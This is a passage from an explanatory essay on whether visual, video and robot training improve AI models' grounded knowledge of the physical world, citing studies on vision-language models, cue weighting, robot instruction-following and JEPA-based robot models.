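The BabyView project records many more children. Its first release (Long et al., 2024) contained 493 hours of recordings from children between six months and five years old. Models trained on these recordings improved as the hours increased, but they still performed worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially at vision.

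If visual experience alone explained how well children learn, a model trained on the same experience should also do well. These models had only a small fraction of a child's visual experience, so they don't fully test that idea. But a child also has an evolved brain, and chooses where to look and what to pick up. The camera records the results of those choices, but the model makes none of its own. This puts it in much the same position as the kittens in Held and Hein's experiment that were carried in a gondola instead of walking.

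### Where visual training helps less than expected

Most leading language models now learn from images as well as text, so they should know the physical world noticeably better than models trained only on text. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared text-only models with the vision-language models that developers had built from them. Both kinds of model answered 1,400 questions that contained no pictures, such as which fruit has the roughest skin and whether a person's elbows are above or below the hips when the hands are behind the back.

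| Text-only model | Its score | Score of the vision-language model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The average gain from visual training was 2.3 percentage points, and Yang and colleagues found no clear advantage. All four differences were positive, so visual training may have helped a little. But moving from the smaller Qwen2 model to the larger one helped about eight times as much as adding vision to the smaller one.

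The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. It scored 92% on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, where people scored 88%, but only 60% on questions about vision. The models did worst on vision, the only sense that some of them had been trained on. The hardest questions were about rotating symbols, folding shapes and moving the body, so the difficulty may be spatial reasoning rather than facts about how things look. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do much better.

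Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly about visible surface features from image-caption pairs. This is plausible because captions rarely mention position or sequence. It would also explain Xu and colleagues' finding that a newer text-trained model could match one trained on images.

A second test by Yang and colleagues had more mixed results. It checked whether models represented a sensory word such as "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". BERT, an old text-only model, had the best overall score, 72%, but CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, did best on visual words. Training on images can therefore improve knowledge of visual words, but attaching an image encoder to a finished language model does not reliably do so.

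### When words and pictures disagree

A model may also see well enough and still rely on the text. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models a picture of a marker on a ruler and a sentence stating roughly where the marker was. The two disagreed slightly. An ideal observer would weigh each source by its reliability:

weight of the picture = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₜ²)

where σₚ and σₜ are the typical errors of the picture and the text. Suppose that the picture puts the marker at 0.50 with a typical error of 0.02, and the sentence puts it at 0.60 with a typical error of 0.04. The picture deserves 80% of the weight, so the best answer is 0.52.

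All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but their weights changed only 11% to 82% as much as they should have. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were just the middle of the range given in the sentence. The models did better when the text was only a hint. When researchers recoloured a banana purple and asked its colour, the models gave the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Calling it a "banana" instead of an "object" in the question lowered this by 4 to 9 percentage points.

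Robots can make the opposite mistake and ignore words. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model, in simulated scenes and gave it an instruction for a different task from the one it had practised there. In a scene where it had practised ten tasks, it followed the new instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where it had practised only one task, it followed the new instruction at most 1% of the time and did the familiar task instead, even when the instruction was gibberish. A second robot model, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of such cases, did the familiar task in 30% and completed neither in 42%.

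In the second kind of scene, the robot did not need the instructions to reproduce the actions in its training recordings, because the arrangement of objects already determined what to do. The program that learned to brake when a dashboard light came on had made a similar mistake. More cameras would not correct either mistake. The robot needs recordings that pair the same scene with different instructions, or feedback when it does the wrong thing.

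Which cue a model follows also depends on what it already knows. The researchers painted a coloured square in the corner of every training picture, with a different colour for each task, and trained the robot further. It never learned to use the square and still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time. The language part of the model already accounted for the training data, so there was little error left to drive learning of the visual cue. A system that starts from language may therefore fail to learn from its other inputs even when they contain the information.

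### Current systems and their foundation in language

Perception remains the weakest part of the leading models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from Google researchers, contains 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they also had to be right on repeated tries and slight variations of the questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, as one would expect if the necessary detail never reached the part of the model that reasons. The models had trained on huge numbers of images, so a lack of pictures is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

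In 2025, Levine told Patel that robots from his company, Physical Intelligence, could fold laundry and try to clean the kitchen in an unfamiliar home. When one robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts, it threw the second back in the bin, which its developers had not expected. But Levine called this work "the very, very early beginning" and gave 2030 as his median estimate for when robots could run a household on their own.

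Many of the best robot models are extended language models. Levine told Patel that π0, his company's robot model, starts from Google's open language model Gemma. Developers add an image encoder and a network that outputs movements, which Levine compares to a small visual cortex and a small motor cortex. The language model mainly contributes knowledge that robot recordings lack. For example, a robot that has never slipped can still infer from a "slippery floor" sign what might happen if it walks there.

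This is good evidence that text is a useful foundation, but not that it is the best one. Anyone short of robot data would start from whatever large model already existed, and developers had large language models available. Levine estimates that his company has between a hundredth and a tenth as much robot data as the data used to train multimodal models.

Video can provide such a foundation too. V-JEPA 2 controlled its arm without a language model. Xie and Alanwar cite another system, mimic-video, which replaced the vision-language model inside a robot model with a video generator and then needed about a tenth as much data to learn. Video models and vision-language models can also be combined. In *JEPA-VLA* (2026), adding V-JEPA 2's encodings to a robot model based on a vision-language model raised its success by 7.4% on one set of tasks and 6.7% on another. On a real robot, the combination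 beat the original model after training on a fifth as many recordings.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, object that this way of building robots reverses the order found in animals. Children attach words to a model of the world they already have, whereas developers start with a model of words and attach images and movements to it. In their example, a robot asked to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile has to know where the cup is, how to hold it and what would happen if it fell, as well as what the sentence means. The order of learning may matter less than they suggest if each part ends up correcting the others, but the coloured square shows one way that starting with language can be a hindrance.

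### Watching compared with acting

Training on video addresses the objection that language models never see the world, but it doesn't let a model learn by acting in it. V-JEPA 2 learned first from videos people had made and then from recordings of robot arms that people controlled. RoboJEPA learned from far more recordings, but people or other programs chose those movements too. Pezzulo and colleagues call such training passive because the learner does not gather its own data.

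Passive training can still produce a system that acts. V-JEPA 2 grasped cups in laboratories it had never seen, although it never controlled an arm during training. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Sutton's argument, in which only experience of one's own actions can teach what actions do. However, after a million hours of video without action data, the model still needed a few dozen hours of recordings that included a robot's actions before it could control one.

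Robots can learn some of what demonstrations leave out from videos of people. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), two robot models trained on demonstrations, π0 and π0.5, did not try again after failing to grasp an object, because the demonstrations never showed the gripper reopening for another attempt after a failure. A model that had also learned from videos of people, who often fumble and try again, did reopen its gripper. The paper argues that this took no new knowledge of physics, only knowledge of when to try again.

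Levine compares learning from video alone to watching sport for a year and only then finding out that you have to play tennis. Someone who knew from the start would watch differently, and Levine expects robots that have practised a task to learn more from videos of it. Robots also make mistakes that are easy to see and often easy to repair. A badly folded shirt is obvious, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice. Levine hopes that robots will soon do useful enough work to collect this kind of experience on the job, but developers will still have to find reliable ways to use it to update the weights.
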